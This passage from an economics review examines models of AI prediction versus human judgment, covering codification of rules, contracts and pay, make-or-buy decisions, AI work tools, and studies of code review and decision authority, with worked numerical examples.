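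Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that the cost of judgment could be effort instead of time. This changes more than they indicate. Suppose each state costs her c to think through, and she always finds the answer without delay. In the original case, where staying is worth 6, she thinks with a forecast if c is below 2. Without one, she thinks about the likelier state if c is below 0.875 and is willing to think about the other if c is below 0.25. The forecast is worth:

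- 2 − c when c is between 0.875 and 2
- 1.125 when c is between 0.25 and 0.875
- 1 + c/2 when c is below 0.25

Lowering c, the effort of thinking, raises the value of the forecast in the first range and lowers it in the third, as before. It has no effect in the middle range, because she thinks about exactly one state with or without a forecast and so saves the same amount either way. The chapter finds that prediction and judgment are complements in this range because it treats thinking as a delay, and she loses more from a delay when the payoff she is waiting for is larger. If thinking takes effort instead, they are complements only where the forecast determines whether she thinks at all.

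### Forgetting

Agrawal and colleagues assume that what a person learns about payoffs by thinking helps her with the current decision but not with later ones. They call this "the application of thought rather than the gathering of experience." The assumption lets them analyze each decision separately. They promise a later section showing that most of their results hold when people remember what they learned, but neither the January 2018 version nor the published chapter contains that section.

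The assumption is reasonable when each case is new. A doctor who works out how much one patient would mind an operation has learned little about the next patient. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud make a similar point about planning, that if the payoffs change every period, an answer found in advance is out of date by the time it is needed. But the assumption is hard to defend for a bank that has worked out what it loses by refusing an honest customer, because it will lose about the same by refusing another one tomorrow. The assumption also fits poorly with the chapter's account of judgment, in which a person who has found a payoff knows it.

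Memory changes the results in two ways. At first, it makes thinking more worthwhile. Suppose a forecast has told the woman which state holds, and she knows that she will face the same choice in the same state later on, which she values half as much as the present one. Without thinking she gets 6 now and the equivalent of 3 later. If she thinks and remembers the answer, she gets 8λ̂ + 4, so thinking is worthwhile when λ̂ is above 0.625 instead of 0.75. (This supposes that she finds the answer before the second choice arrives.)

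Once she has worked out the payoffs in both states, thinking better or faster no longer helps her with that kind of decision. She can expect 8 per decision with a forecast and 7 without one. In half of all cases, the forecast is useless to her because moving is better in both states or worse in both. In *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb study how the possibility that a forecast will become useless affects the price of predictions when people learn payoffs by experiencing a state.

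Assuming that past judgments are forgotten therefore makes the demand for judgment higher than it would be for decisions that recur with the same payoffs. A bank that has just bought a fraud model may need a lot of judgment to decide how much the model's mistakes cost. If those answers still hold the next year, the bank will need much less judgment then, even if the model's forecasts keep improving.

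## Which judgments stay with people when some can be written into rules?

Once a bank knows what it loses by refusing an honest customer, it can put the figure into its software. Economists call this codification, which means turning a judgment into a rule that a machine can apply. The two-state models don't allow for it, but Agrawal and colleagues add it near the end of their 2019 chapter, in a version with many states. In that version, people still judge the cases that are too rare for anyone to have written a rule but familiar enough for the machine to identify.

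### Three groups of cases

Suppose there are N states, numbered from the most likely to the least likely.

- In states 1 to k, someone already knows the best action. The machine identifies the state and carries out the action.
- In states k + 1 to m, the machine can identify the state but has no rule for it. A person has to work out what the risky action would pay, which multiplies the payoff by λ̂, the quality of judgment.
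- The machine can't tell the remaining states apart. The best choice is then the safe action, and a machine can take that too.

With B = vR + (1 − v)S as before, and all states equally likely, the expected payoff is

V = [kB + (m − k)λ̂B + (N − m)S] / N

Let N = 100, R = 10, S = 6, r = 0, v = 0.5 and λ̂ = 0.9. A case is then worth 8 if a rule covers it, 7.2 if a person judges it and 6 if it gets the default.

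| Coded states (k) | Identifiable states (m) | Expected payoff | Gain from raising λ̂ by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 6.64 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 60 | 6.88 | 0.032 |
| 60 | 60 | 7.20 | 0 |

When the machine learns to identify twenty more states, the return to judgment doubles. When someone then writes rules for all the states that people were judging, the return falls to zero, although the expected payoff is the highest so far. The return to λ̂ is B(m − k)/N, so better prediction makes judgment more valuable only if the machine learns to identify states faster than people write rules for them.

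Assuming that all states are equally likely probably exaggerates the effect of raising m, because the states a machine learns last tend to be rare. Suppose the second state is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. The first 20 states then make up 69% of cases, and raising m from 40 to 60 increases the share that people judge from 13% to 21%, rather than from 20% to 40%.

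Agrawal and colleagues assume that nobody thinks about the states in the default group. This is reasonable with 60 equally likely states in that group, because good news about one of them hardly changes the value of the risky action. A person would need to find at least 13 more good states than bad ones before taking the risk, and 13 rounds of thought at λ̂ = 0.9 would reduce her payoff by about three-quarters.

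They conclude that the most complex tasks may be easier to automate than moderately complex ones, because when nobody knows a better choice than the default, a machine can apply the default as well as a person can. Other economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, assume that people have the advantage in complex tasks.

This depends on the machine detecting when it can't identify the state, which it always does in the model. If it instead misclassified every case in the default group as one of the coded states, it would take the risky action about half the time, for an average payoff of 5 instead of 6. In the first row of the table, these mistakes would lower the payoff by 0.30 per decision, more than the 0.24 that people's judgment adds. Someone who can tell that a case only looks like a coded state could therefore be valuable in the default group too, though the model gives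 her no role there.

### When a rule is worth writing

The chapter doesn't model how judgments become rules, but its payoffs can be used to estimate when a rule is worth writing. A rule saves the time spent thinking, which is worth 8 − 7.2 = 0.8 each time the state arises. If the rule costs 40 to write and test, it is worth writing when the state will arise more than 50 times. If λ̂ is 0.98, the saving is only 0.16 and the threshold rises to 250 times. People who judge well therefore keep more of the work, because replacing them with rules gains less.

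This calculation suits unexamined payoffs. With undescribable ones, repetition helps only if a system can learn the rule from examples of what people chose.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of progress may come in sequence. Better prediction gives people new cases to judge, and someone can then study their decisions and program those judgments. A rise in the return to judgment may therefore last only until k catches up with m.

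A written rule can also stop working because people adapt to it. Prat points out that a bank trains its fraud model on past payments and assumes that future ones will come from the same process. But fraudsters change what they do in response to the model, and honest applicants also change what they report to improve their chances. An industry of consultants already studies university admissions criteria and advises applicants on how to meet them, so a feature that used to identify good applicants may come to identify those who got good advice instead.

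Before adopting a rule, the organisation has to judge how people will respond to it. It has no data on how they would behave under a rule that doesn't exist yet, so Prat thinks it has to estimate a model of their aims and choices. As a result, some coded states may need judgment again. This is not a reason to leave every decision to people, because applicants can learn the habits of human decision-makers too.

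### Contracts and employment

Agrawal and colleagues expect better prediction to make contracts more complete, with instructions for more states, because deciding in advance what to do in a state is worthwhile only if someone will be able to identify that state.

In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) distinguishes what the parties to a contract could foresee from what they have foreseen. Anyone can foresee that the price of oil may rise, but two firms may still sign a contract without thinking about it and so fail to link the contract price to the price of oil.

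In Tirole's model, however, contracts can be too complete. Suppose a buyer orders software in a standard design that has a 25% chance of not fitting the buyer's needs. If it doesn't fit, it is worth 40 less to the buyer until the seller adapts it, which costs the seller nothing. If they split the gain from adapting it equally, the buyer pays 20 extra. The buyer can avoid this by studying the design before signing and ordering the right version. But the software ends up the same either way, so the study only shifts money from the seller to the buyer, and its cost is a loss to the two combined. Some study is worthwhile, though, if late changes are expensive.

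A machine that finds design problems in advance may save the cost of late changes, or it may just help each side bargain. Tirole finds that buyers search less for these problems when they trust the seller not to exploit a gap in the contract, or when they own the seller's technology and can fix the design themselves.

If m rises and k does not, the contract has to leave more to judgment and can't specify in advance what the person should do. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) distinguished employment contracts from sales contracts and asked when people would rationally prefer an employment contract and what limits they would put on the employer's authority. Under an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and the employer decides later what she should do. This works well if the employer can judge what an action is worth, but if the worker is the one who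 can, the employer also has to let her decide.

Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, disputes the usual argument for employment, which is that it lets a firm adapt more easily than buying each service separately. A firm can ask an independent IT specialist to work on its database today and its website tomorrow, just as it can ask an employee, but the contractor can refuse or charge more.

Suppose a day's work by a translator is worth 10 to a firm. Her time costs her 2 on quiet days and 8 on busy ones, which are equally likely, and the firm can't tell them apart. If it offers 8 a day, she always accepts and the firm keeps 2. If it offers 2, she accepts half the time and the firm keeps 4 on average. If it pays a salary of a little over 5 a day, it keeps almost 5, as long as she values the job enough to come in on busy days. Employment is the most profitable arrangement here even though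 she has only one task and there is nothing to adapt to.

A larger middle group may still favour employment because, according to Raith, firms pay a regular wage only to people who always have something to do. Someone who can judge only one rare state would be idle most of the time. If she can judge forty states that each arise in 1% of cases, she has work in 40% of cases, and hiring her becomes more attractive.

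### Paying for judgment

If nobody can describe good judgment in advance, a firm can't write an enforceable promise to pay for it. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that better prediction will lead firms to base more pay on a supervisor's subjective assessment of the work.

*Objective versus Subjective Performance Indicators in Incentive Contracts* reports Murphy and Oyer's (2003) finding that nearly two-thirds of the companies in their sample based bonuses partly on subjective assessments. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) describe what can happen without such assessments. Sears paid mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need.

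In their model, the firm and the worker can both see whether she contributed something of value, but a court can check only an imperfect measure, which sometimes improves when her contribution doesn't. The firm can offer one bonus based on the contribution it sees and another based on the measure. No court can make it pay the first bonus, but if it refuses, it loses her trust and must rely on the measured bonus alone or close down. It therefore keeps its promise only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the bonus.

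The table uses the values from one of their examples, with a discount rate of 8%, an outside wage of 0.02, an effort-cost parameter of 3 and a contribution worth 1. Distortion is the variance of effort's effect on the measure, relative to its effect on the contribution.

| Distortion of the measure | Subjective bonus | Measured bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 3.17 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
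| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |

At first, a better measure makes the relationship more profitable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its promise and can credibly offer a slightly larger subjective bonus. Once the measure is good enough to support a profitable contract by itself, further improvement means the firm loses less if trust breaks down, so the subjective bonus shrinks. When the measure's distortion falls below about 0.92, the worker can't trust any promise of a subjective bonus.

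The same reasoning applies to the three groups of cases. With k = 20, a firm that loses its employees' trust can take the safe action in the middle group and get 6.40. Judgment raises this to 6.64 when m is 40 and to 6.88 when m is 60, before subtracting what the firm pays for it. A higher m therefore gives the firm more reason to keep its promises. If k and m are both 60, the firm gains nothing from judgment and has no reason to keep its promises. Subjective pay should spread, as Agrawal and his co-authors expect, only where prediction improves faster than codification.

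Prat considers what pay should reward. A university that rewards its leaders for its long-term reputation instead of their students' grades ties pay more closely to its real aim, but may give them little reason to adopt new prediction technology. Prat argues that as the technology gets cheaper, giving people incentives to exercise good judgment becomes relatively more important, which favours schemes that reward judgment.

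The problem with judgment could become relatively larger without growing, if the problem of getting leaders to adopt prediction shrinks. In the many-state model, careless judgment does more harm overall only if m − k grows. A university that wants to reward judgment still has to convince its leaders that it will pay, which is the difficulty Baker and his co-authors describe.

### Buying judgment or keeping it in the firm

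The last application in the chapter is to the boundaries of firms. A buyer needs someone to make the decisions and has three options:

- A fixed-price contract covers the coded states and the default. The seller bears the cost of any judgment, so she exercises none, and the middle group gets the safe action.
- Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the seller for the cost of judgment.
- Under integration, the buyer makes the decisions in-house. Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment costs more this way, and that each improvement in it costs more too.

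In their algebra, integration becomes more attractive as m rises and less attractive as k rises. In their closing discussion, they say the opposite, that firms will integrate more if k rises faster and less if m rises faster. They explain this by the higher cost of judgment in an integrated firm.

Suppose the buyer can choose a λ̂ of 0.90 or 0.95. An outside seller can provide the first at a cost of 0.10 per decision and the second at 0.20. In-house, they cost 0.15 and 0.35. The table gives the buyer's payoff from the better choice, after costs.

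| | Fixed price | Cost-plus | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 20, m = 40 | 6.40 | 6.54 | 6.49 |
| k = 20, m = 60 | 6.40 | 6.84 | 6.73 |
| k = 60, m = 60 | 7.20 | 7.10 | 7.05 |

Compared with a fixed price, integration does better as m rises and worse as k rises, consistent with the algebra. Its shortfall against cost-plus grows from 0.05 to 0.11 as m rises, because the buyer wants better judgment and improvements cost more in-house. The closing discussion describes this effect, but the effect does not imply that a higher k brings more integration. A higher k only narrows the gap with cost-plus, and by then a fixed price is better than either.

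This holds for any costs that fit the chapter's assumptions. Here n is (m − k)/N, λ_I is the best in-house quality of judgment, and λ_C is the best quality under cost-plus. As n rises, integration's advantage over a fixed price changes at the rate λ_I B − S, which is positive whenever judgment is worth having. Integration's advantage over cost-plus changes at the rate B(λ_I − λ_C), which is never positive. If the buyer can choose the quality of judgment under both arrangements, cost-plus always beats integration, so the model gives no reason to integrate.

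Integration can beat a cost-plus contract only if the contract has some defect, and the model contains a possible one. A seller on cost-plus earns the same however well she judges, so she has no reason to choose the quality of judgment that the buyer wants. Suppose she provides a λ̂ of only 0.80, at a cost of 0.02. The buyer's payoff under cost-plus is then 6.46 when m is 40 and 6.54 when m is 60, so integration is ahead by 0.03 and 0.19 respectively. Under this assumption, having more cases that need judgment favours integration and having more coded cases favours a fixed price, as the algebra implies and contrary to the closing discussion.

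Earlier work on contracting supports the same conclusion. The chapter's model follows Tadelis's *Complexity, Flexibility, and the Make-or-Buy Decision* (2002), which studied the cost of haggling when an incomplete contract needs changes. In a related model, Bajari and Tadelis (2000) found that complexity favours cost-plus contracts over fixed-price ones, and in-house production over buying from others.

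The chapter's evidence comes from large US airlines, which use regional partners for some of their flights and own some of those partners. According to Agrawal and his co-authors, Forbes and Lederman (2009) found in *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry* that airlines rely more on partners they own where bad weather often forces schedule changes. In *Does vertical integration affect firm performance?*, Forbes and Lederman (2010) compared airlines at the same airport on the same day. Those that owned their regional partners had a better record on delays and cancellations, and their advantage was larger in bad weather.

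Weather is a useful test because ownership can't affect it. In most industries, a link between integration and incomplete contracts could run in either direction, since firms that own their suppliers have less reason to write detailed contracts. *The Value of Relational Adaptation in Outsourcing* attributes the airlines' difficulty to a conflict of interest, because a schedule change that suits the large airline may reduce the regional carrier's profit. The difficulty may therefore have little to do with unknown payoffs, since the large airline may know exactly which flight it wants to delay and still have trouble getting an independent partner to delay it. The evidence supports owning a partner when many decisions have to wait until the day, whether or not they need judgment in the narrow sense.

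## What changes when AI does the work as well as the forecasting?

In the models so far, a machine makes forecasts and people do everything else. Newer systems also write programs, draft reports and help design products. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, extend their theory to such tools. (Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind.) They divide what a person contributes into three abilities:

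- Implementation skill is the ability to turn effort into a successful piece of work.
- Opportunity judgment is the ability to see where to start or what to improve next.
- Payoff judgment is the ability to recognise what a result is good for and make use of it.

### Improving a task step by step

Suppose a designer is working on a product. In each round she sees something to improve with probability γ, and if she sees nothing, the work ends. When she sees an opportunity, she puts in effort e. The improvement succeeds with probability p, which depends on her effort, her implementation skill s and the quality of her tool θ. A success is worth Δ if she can make use of it, which she can with probability α. Her expected net gain from each opportunity is

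M = p(se; θ)αΔ − c(e; θ)

where c is the cost of effort. With δ again standing for what a payoff keeps of its value after one period's delay, the whole task is worth

V = γM / (1 − δγ)

By assumption, a better tool makes success more likely or effort less burdensome, and also makes extra effort less worthwhile. The designer therefore gains more from each improvement while working less on it.

The table uses an example adapted from theirs, in which p is the square root of se + θ, each unit of effort costs 40, Δ is 80 and delay costs nothing. The designer starts with s = 1, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, so she finds one opportunity on average. Without a tool, she spends 10 on effort, succeeds half the time and is left with 10.

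| Tool quality (θ) | Value of the task | Gain from raising s from 0.5 to 1 | Gain from raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 | Gain from raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 3 | 12.5 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0 | 12.5 | 60 |
| 0.64 | 32 | 0 | 16 | 96 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 120 |

Implementation skill loses its value as the tool improves. At θ = 0.25 the tool succeeds half the time by itself, and neither a skilled nor an unskilled designer has any reason to add to its work.

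Opportunity judgment always complements the tool. A designer with a γ of 0.8 finds four opportunities on average, so a tool that raises the gain from each opportunity is worth four times as much to her as to a designer who averages one.

Payoff judgment complements the tool only if improvements succeed more often with the tool than without it, after the designer has adjusted her effort. In the upper rows of the table, she reduces her effort just enough to keep her chance of success the same, so the return to payoff judgment stays at 12.5. The return rises only when the tool alone succeeds more often than she did without it.

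The return can also fall. Suppose a designer without a tool succeeds 80% of the time if she works hard, at a cost of 10, and never succeeds otherwise. She then gets a tool that succeeds 60% of the time by itself, or 80% if she works hard. With α at 0.5, the extra 20 percentage points are worth 8, less than the cost of her effort, so she leaves the work to the tool. Her net gain rises from 22 to 24. But raising α to 0.6 would now add only 4.8, compared with 6.4 without the tool, because she has fewer successes to make use of.

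In the medical example that Agrawal and his co-authors give, a doctor with an AI diagnostic tool puts less effort into the diagnosis but still gets it right more often. The tool is therefore worth more to a doctor who is more likely to know a treatment.

### Two meanings of "opportunity"

The 2025 result about opportunity judgment sounds like the opposite of the 2018 finding on hidden opportunities, but it concerns a different ability.

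In the 2018 model, a person already has two actions to choose from, and a favourable forecast can lead her to take the risky one without any judgment. In the 2025 model, she has nothing to decide until she notices an improvement worth making. The tool can't carry out an improvement that nobody has noticed, so noticing one always changes what happens next, and a better tool makes noticing more worthwhile.

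A radiologist who realises that a patient would be happy to wait has spotted a hidden opportunity. If she realises that the hospital could use its old scans to look for a different disease, she is using opportunity judgment.

Spotting hidden opportunities and hidden costs is closer to payoff judgment, since both are about what an action is worth. Agrawal and colleagues compare the case in which a tool lowers the return to payoff judgment with a similar possibility in their 2019 chapter. The match is loose, though, because someone who spots a hidden cost gains by avoiding the risky action, whereas payoff judgment in the general 2025 model only helps people get more out of work that has succeeded. The payoff in that model also doesn't have to be impossible to write down, since the same α could describe a designer's talent for selling the finished product.

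### When the tool also finds the opportunities

The claim that opportunity judgment always complements the tool depends on γ being the same with and without the tool. That assumption is reasonable for a drawing program, but less so for a chatbot, which someone can ask what to improve in a draft. Agrawal and his co-authors mention in a footnote that a tool might enhance opportunity judgment directly, but they don't work out how this would affect the value of that judgment.

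Suppose the tool catches half of the opportunities that a person misses. In a task with one round, someone with a γ of 0.5 now finds an opportunity 75% of the time, and someone with a γ of 0.8 finds one 90% of the time. The tool adds more for the person with worse judgment, so it is a substitute for judgment.

If the task continues and delay doesn't reduce payoffs, the tool raises the average number of opportunities the first person finds from one to three, and the second person's from four to nine. The tool now adds more for the person with better judgment, because each opportunity it catches keeps the work going, and she finds more in the extra rounds. But if each round of delay halves the payoff, the tool again adds more for the person with worse judgment. A tool that suggests ideas could therefore raise the return to opportunity judgment in a long project and lower it in a short or urgent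 one.

### Full automation

Agrawal and his co-authors treat full automation as a separate case. They give an automated system a lower γ and α than a person would have, because someone has to specify the system's judgment before the work begins.

Even a modest difference in γ matters when a task has many rounds. A designer with a γ of 0.8 finds four opportunities, while an automated system with a γ of 0.6 finds only 1.5. If the designer nets 10 from each opportunity, the system must net about 27 from each to match her. If a better tool raises her net gain to 16, the system needs about 43. They conclude that progress in tools could make full automation less common.

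This argument assumes that the designer's tool improves while the automated system stays the same. But the same language model can assist a designer and run an automated system, so progress may well improve both. If the system's γ rose to 0.78, it would need only about 18 per opportunity. It could get 20 if it succeeded half the time, had the designer's payoff judgment and cost almost nothing to run. Whether better tools discourage automation depends mostly on how quickly the system's judgment catches up, which the economic model takes as given.

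### Pay and teams

Based on the model, Agrawal and his co-authors expect that if pay follows what people produce, inequality will fall at first, as tools compensate for weak implementation skill, and rise later, as tools magnify differences in opportunity judgment.

They also say that inequality would fall and then rise even if everyone had the same judgment. This result comes from a formula that allows negative effort. In the example above, at θ = 0.25, the formula gives the unskilled designer 25 and the skilled one 20, because it credits the unskilled designer for negative effort. If effort can't fall below zero, both get 20 and remain equal however good the tool becomes. In this example, a later rise in inequality therefore has to come from differences in judgment.

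Their last result concerns a team of two, one better at seeing opportunities and the other at assessing payoffs. If the payoff specialist does the work, the opportunity specialist has to tell her about every opportunity. If the opportunity specialist does it, she needs to consult her colleague only when an improvement succeeds. The drawback Agrawal and his co-authors see in this second arrangement is that the opportunity specialist works less hard when each success requires a consultation.

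But the team bears that cost, so it should want her to take it into account. If the two are equally good at the work, she could put in the same effort as her colleague would, and the team would still spend less on communication. The person who sees what needs doing should then do it, and the payoff specialist should have control only if she is better at the work itself.

### Has judgment become the bottleneck?

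If AI does more of the work and judgment complements it, judgment should become scarcer relative to everything else. Software development is a good place to look for this because developers have adopted AI quickly and keep records of each stage of their work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before it takes effect. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

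The average number of pull requests per active developer at the company more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted, put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. It is therefore uncertain how much of the increase in output came from AI.

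The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgment have become the bottleneck. People reviewed more code in total. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, if the shares and the growth in volume refer to roughly the same periods. But the company met most of the extra demand by automating review, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better tools discourage automation.

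It also isn't clear what the company lost by doing this. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the human review added little, or the harm may take longer to appear, since these measures don't cover outages or code that becomes harder to maintain.

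Counting reviews doesn't measure judgment in the economists' sense, because the records list forecasts and judgments about payoffs alike as human review. A reviewer is forecasting when she asks whether a change will crash the program, and judging a payoff when she asks whether the feature is worth having.

Adopting AI raised output by an estimated 86% among managers, compared with 27% to 42% among most engineers. This difference fits a model in which AI tools replace implementation skill and help people who already know what needs doing. However, many managers had been writing little code, so a small absolute increase would look large as a percentage.

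Evidence from public projects is mixed on whether AI-assisted work gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people other than the writer reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Less review could mean that judgment is scarce, or that the people running these projects don't think review is worth the time.

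### More code, fewer releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked further along the production process. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The one-year gap reduces the risk that the comparison group was also using AI in private.

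They estimate that adopting every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, raises coding activity by 180%. They measure this activity in commits, which are saved bundles of changes. The number of projects that developers work on rises by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The gains shrink in much the same way for individual kinds of tool:

| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
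|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents that a developer supervises | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, sometimes assisted by AI. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. With that value, multiplying the output of one stage by A, while human effort at the next stage stays the same, multiplies the next stage's output by

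[wA⁻³ + (1 − w)]^(−1/3)

where w is the initial weight of the earlier stage's output. If w is one half, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Extra human effort at the later stage would then be very valuable.

The need for people to review what AI produces is an assumption of the model. The elasticity is inferred from how quickly the gains shrink in the data. The human effort that holds back releases might be judgment about whether a product is ready, or testing, coordination and paperwork. Developers may also put more into each release instead of releasing more often, which would make the increase in output look smaller than it is.

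Sales of judgment would be easier to see in what people use. Demirer and his co-authors found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of four large software marketplaces and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. One possible explanation is that AI has made apps easier to build without helping people see which ones are worth building, which is roughly opportunity judgment. Another is that users need time to find new apps. The data can't separate the two explanations.

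### Looking for judgment in jobs and pay

Employment figures are an even less direct measure of the value of judgment. If firms hired fewer young people in jobs that AI can do, that would fit the 2025 model, since beginners presumably offer more implementation skill than judgment. But firms might also hire fewer beginners because remote work makes them harder to train. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much of the work is remote. Even a clear effect of AI on hiring would show only that beginners' work had lost value, not that employers had started to pay more for judgment.

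Pay for decision-making skill would be better evidence, if researchers could measure that skill separately from experience and technical ability. Agrawal and his co-authors report that Law and Shen (2025) found that AI adoption raised the value of soft skills, such as customer service, relative to hard skills, such as working with databases. Good customer service involves working out what a customer wants, but it also takes patience and tact, so a rise in its value does not necessarily mean that judgment has become more valuable.

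Most of the reviewed workplace studies find that AI helps less experienced or less productive workers the most. This supports the claim that tools replace implementation skill, but the studies don't measure judgment separately.

Roldán-Monés (2024) gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters who got the tool made their arguments clearer, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric, refutation and the quality of their arguments. This experiment is the closest that Agrawal and his co-authors come to a direct test. They suggest that clarity reflects implementation skill and the other scores reflect judgment. If so, the tool replaced implementation skill and complemented judgment.

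The random assignment makes it likely that the tool caused these improvements. It doesn't establish that judgment explains the difference between strong and weak debaters, because nobody assigned judgment at random or measured it beforehand. Strong debaters may have known more about the subject or asked the tool better questions. They may also have already been so clear that only their other scores could improve much.

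## Who should decide, the person or the machine?

In the models so far, a person makes the final decision wherever judgment could matter. An organisation could instead let the machine decide. It could also leave the decision with a person who approves whatever the machine recommends, which has the same effect.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes between an employer's or employee's formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. For example, a company's top executives have formal authority over its divisions' projects, but they often approve the projects without scrutiny, which leaves real authority with the divisions.

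In the model, an employer and an employee have to choose one of several projects that look alike at first. Some would be disastrous, so neither chooses blindly. The employer's favourite project is worth B to her, and the employee's favourite is worth b to him. She would get αB from his favourite and he would get βb from hers, where α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far their interests agree. Each investigates the projects, and she learns all the payoffs with probability E while he learns them with probability h.

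If she has formal authority and knows the payoffs, she picks her own favourite. If only he knows them, she accepts his proposal, because αB is better than nothing, and he has real authority. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)hαB

If she gives him formal authority, he picks his favourite whenever he knows the payoffs and otherwise takes her suggestion. Her payoff is then

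hαB + (1 − h)EB

Suppose a principal and her agent can each investigate a decision. She learns the payoffs with probability E, and he learns them with probability h. Her preferred option gives her B, and his gives her αB on average. If E and h stay the same, she gets Eh(1 − α)B more on average by keeping the right to decide, because who has that right matters only when both know the payoffs. But he will investigate harder if she can't overrule him. Suppose B is 10, α is 0.9 and E is 0.5. If he learns the payoffs 60% of the time when she has the right to decide, she gets 7.7 on average. Giving him the right would lower this to 7.4 if he worked no harder, but would raise it to 8.6 if he learned the payoffs 90% of the time.

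An employer can get some of this benefit without giving up the right to decide. If she oversees so many activities that she rarely has time to investigate, she overrules her employees less and they show more initiative. Aghion and Tirole argue that, in a sense, the best organisations always operate in a state of overload. She can also let an employee go ahead without her approval but keep the power to stop the project later. If stopping it is expensive, she will stop it only when his choice would lose her a lot.

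### Limited attention

In the last model of their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues consider a person with formal authority over decisions for which a machine makes forecasts. Overloading her with decisions does not improve the machine's forecasts, because their quality does not depend on whether she interferes. She leaves some decisions to the machine only because her attention is limited.

The cases differ in Δ, the size of the hidden opportunities and hidden costs. If she doesn't monitor a kind of case, the forecast alone settles what happens, and the machine has real authority. If she does, she may spot a hidden feature. But the more kinds of case she monitors, the lower λ_B becomes, which is her chance of spotting a hidden cost in any of them. (The model leaves λ_G, her chance of spotting a hidden opportunity, unchanged.) With e again standing for the probability that the machine reveals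 the state, monitoring adds this much to the expected payoff of a decision:

(ρ/4) × [(1 − e)λ_G(R + Δ + r − 2S) + eλ_B(S + Δ − R)]

The gain rises with Δ, so she monitors the kinds of case with the highest stakes and leaves those below some cut-off d to the machine.

Suppose R = 10, S = 8, r = 0 and ρ = 0.4, and there are four equally common kinds of case, with stakes of 7, 8, 9 and 10. She spots 60% of hidden opportunities however many kinds she monitors. The last two columns show the total gain from one decision of each kind.

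| Kinds monitored | Chance of spotting a hidden cost | Gain if e = 0.2 | Gain if e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

When the machine seldom gives a forecast, the person monitors all four kinds of decision. When it usually gives one, she leaves the kind with the lowest stakes to the machine. Her judgment would still improve those decisions by 0.19 each, but monitoring them would distract her and lose 0.25 on the other three kinds. Someone who looked only at the unmonitored decisions would see avoidable mistakes and might wrongly conclude that she should monitor them too.

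In the model, the person knows the stakes of each kind of case before looking at it. In practice, a routine category can contain a high-stakes exception, and she will miss it if she has stopped checking those cases.

### Does better prediction give the machine more authority?

Agrawal and colleagues prove that better prediction raises the cut-off, and so widens the machine's share, if

λ_B(S + d − R) ≤ λ_G(R + d + r − 2S)

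Better prediction therefore doesn't increase the value of her judgment in the cases at the cut-off. If she is equally good at spotting costs and opportunities, d drops out and the condition becomes S − r ≤ 2(R − S), which is the condition under which general judgment and prediction are not complements. The original condition holds for R = 10, S = 6, r = 0 and d = 5, where the ratio of its two sides is 1 to 3. It fails for R = 10, S = 8, r = 0 and d = 7, where the ratio is 5 to 1.

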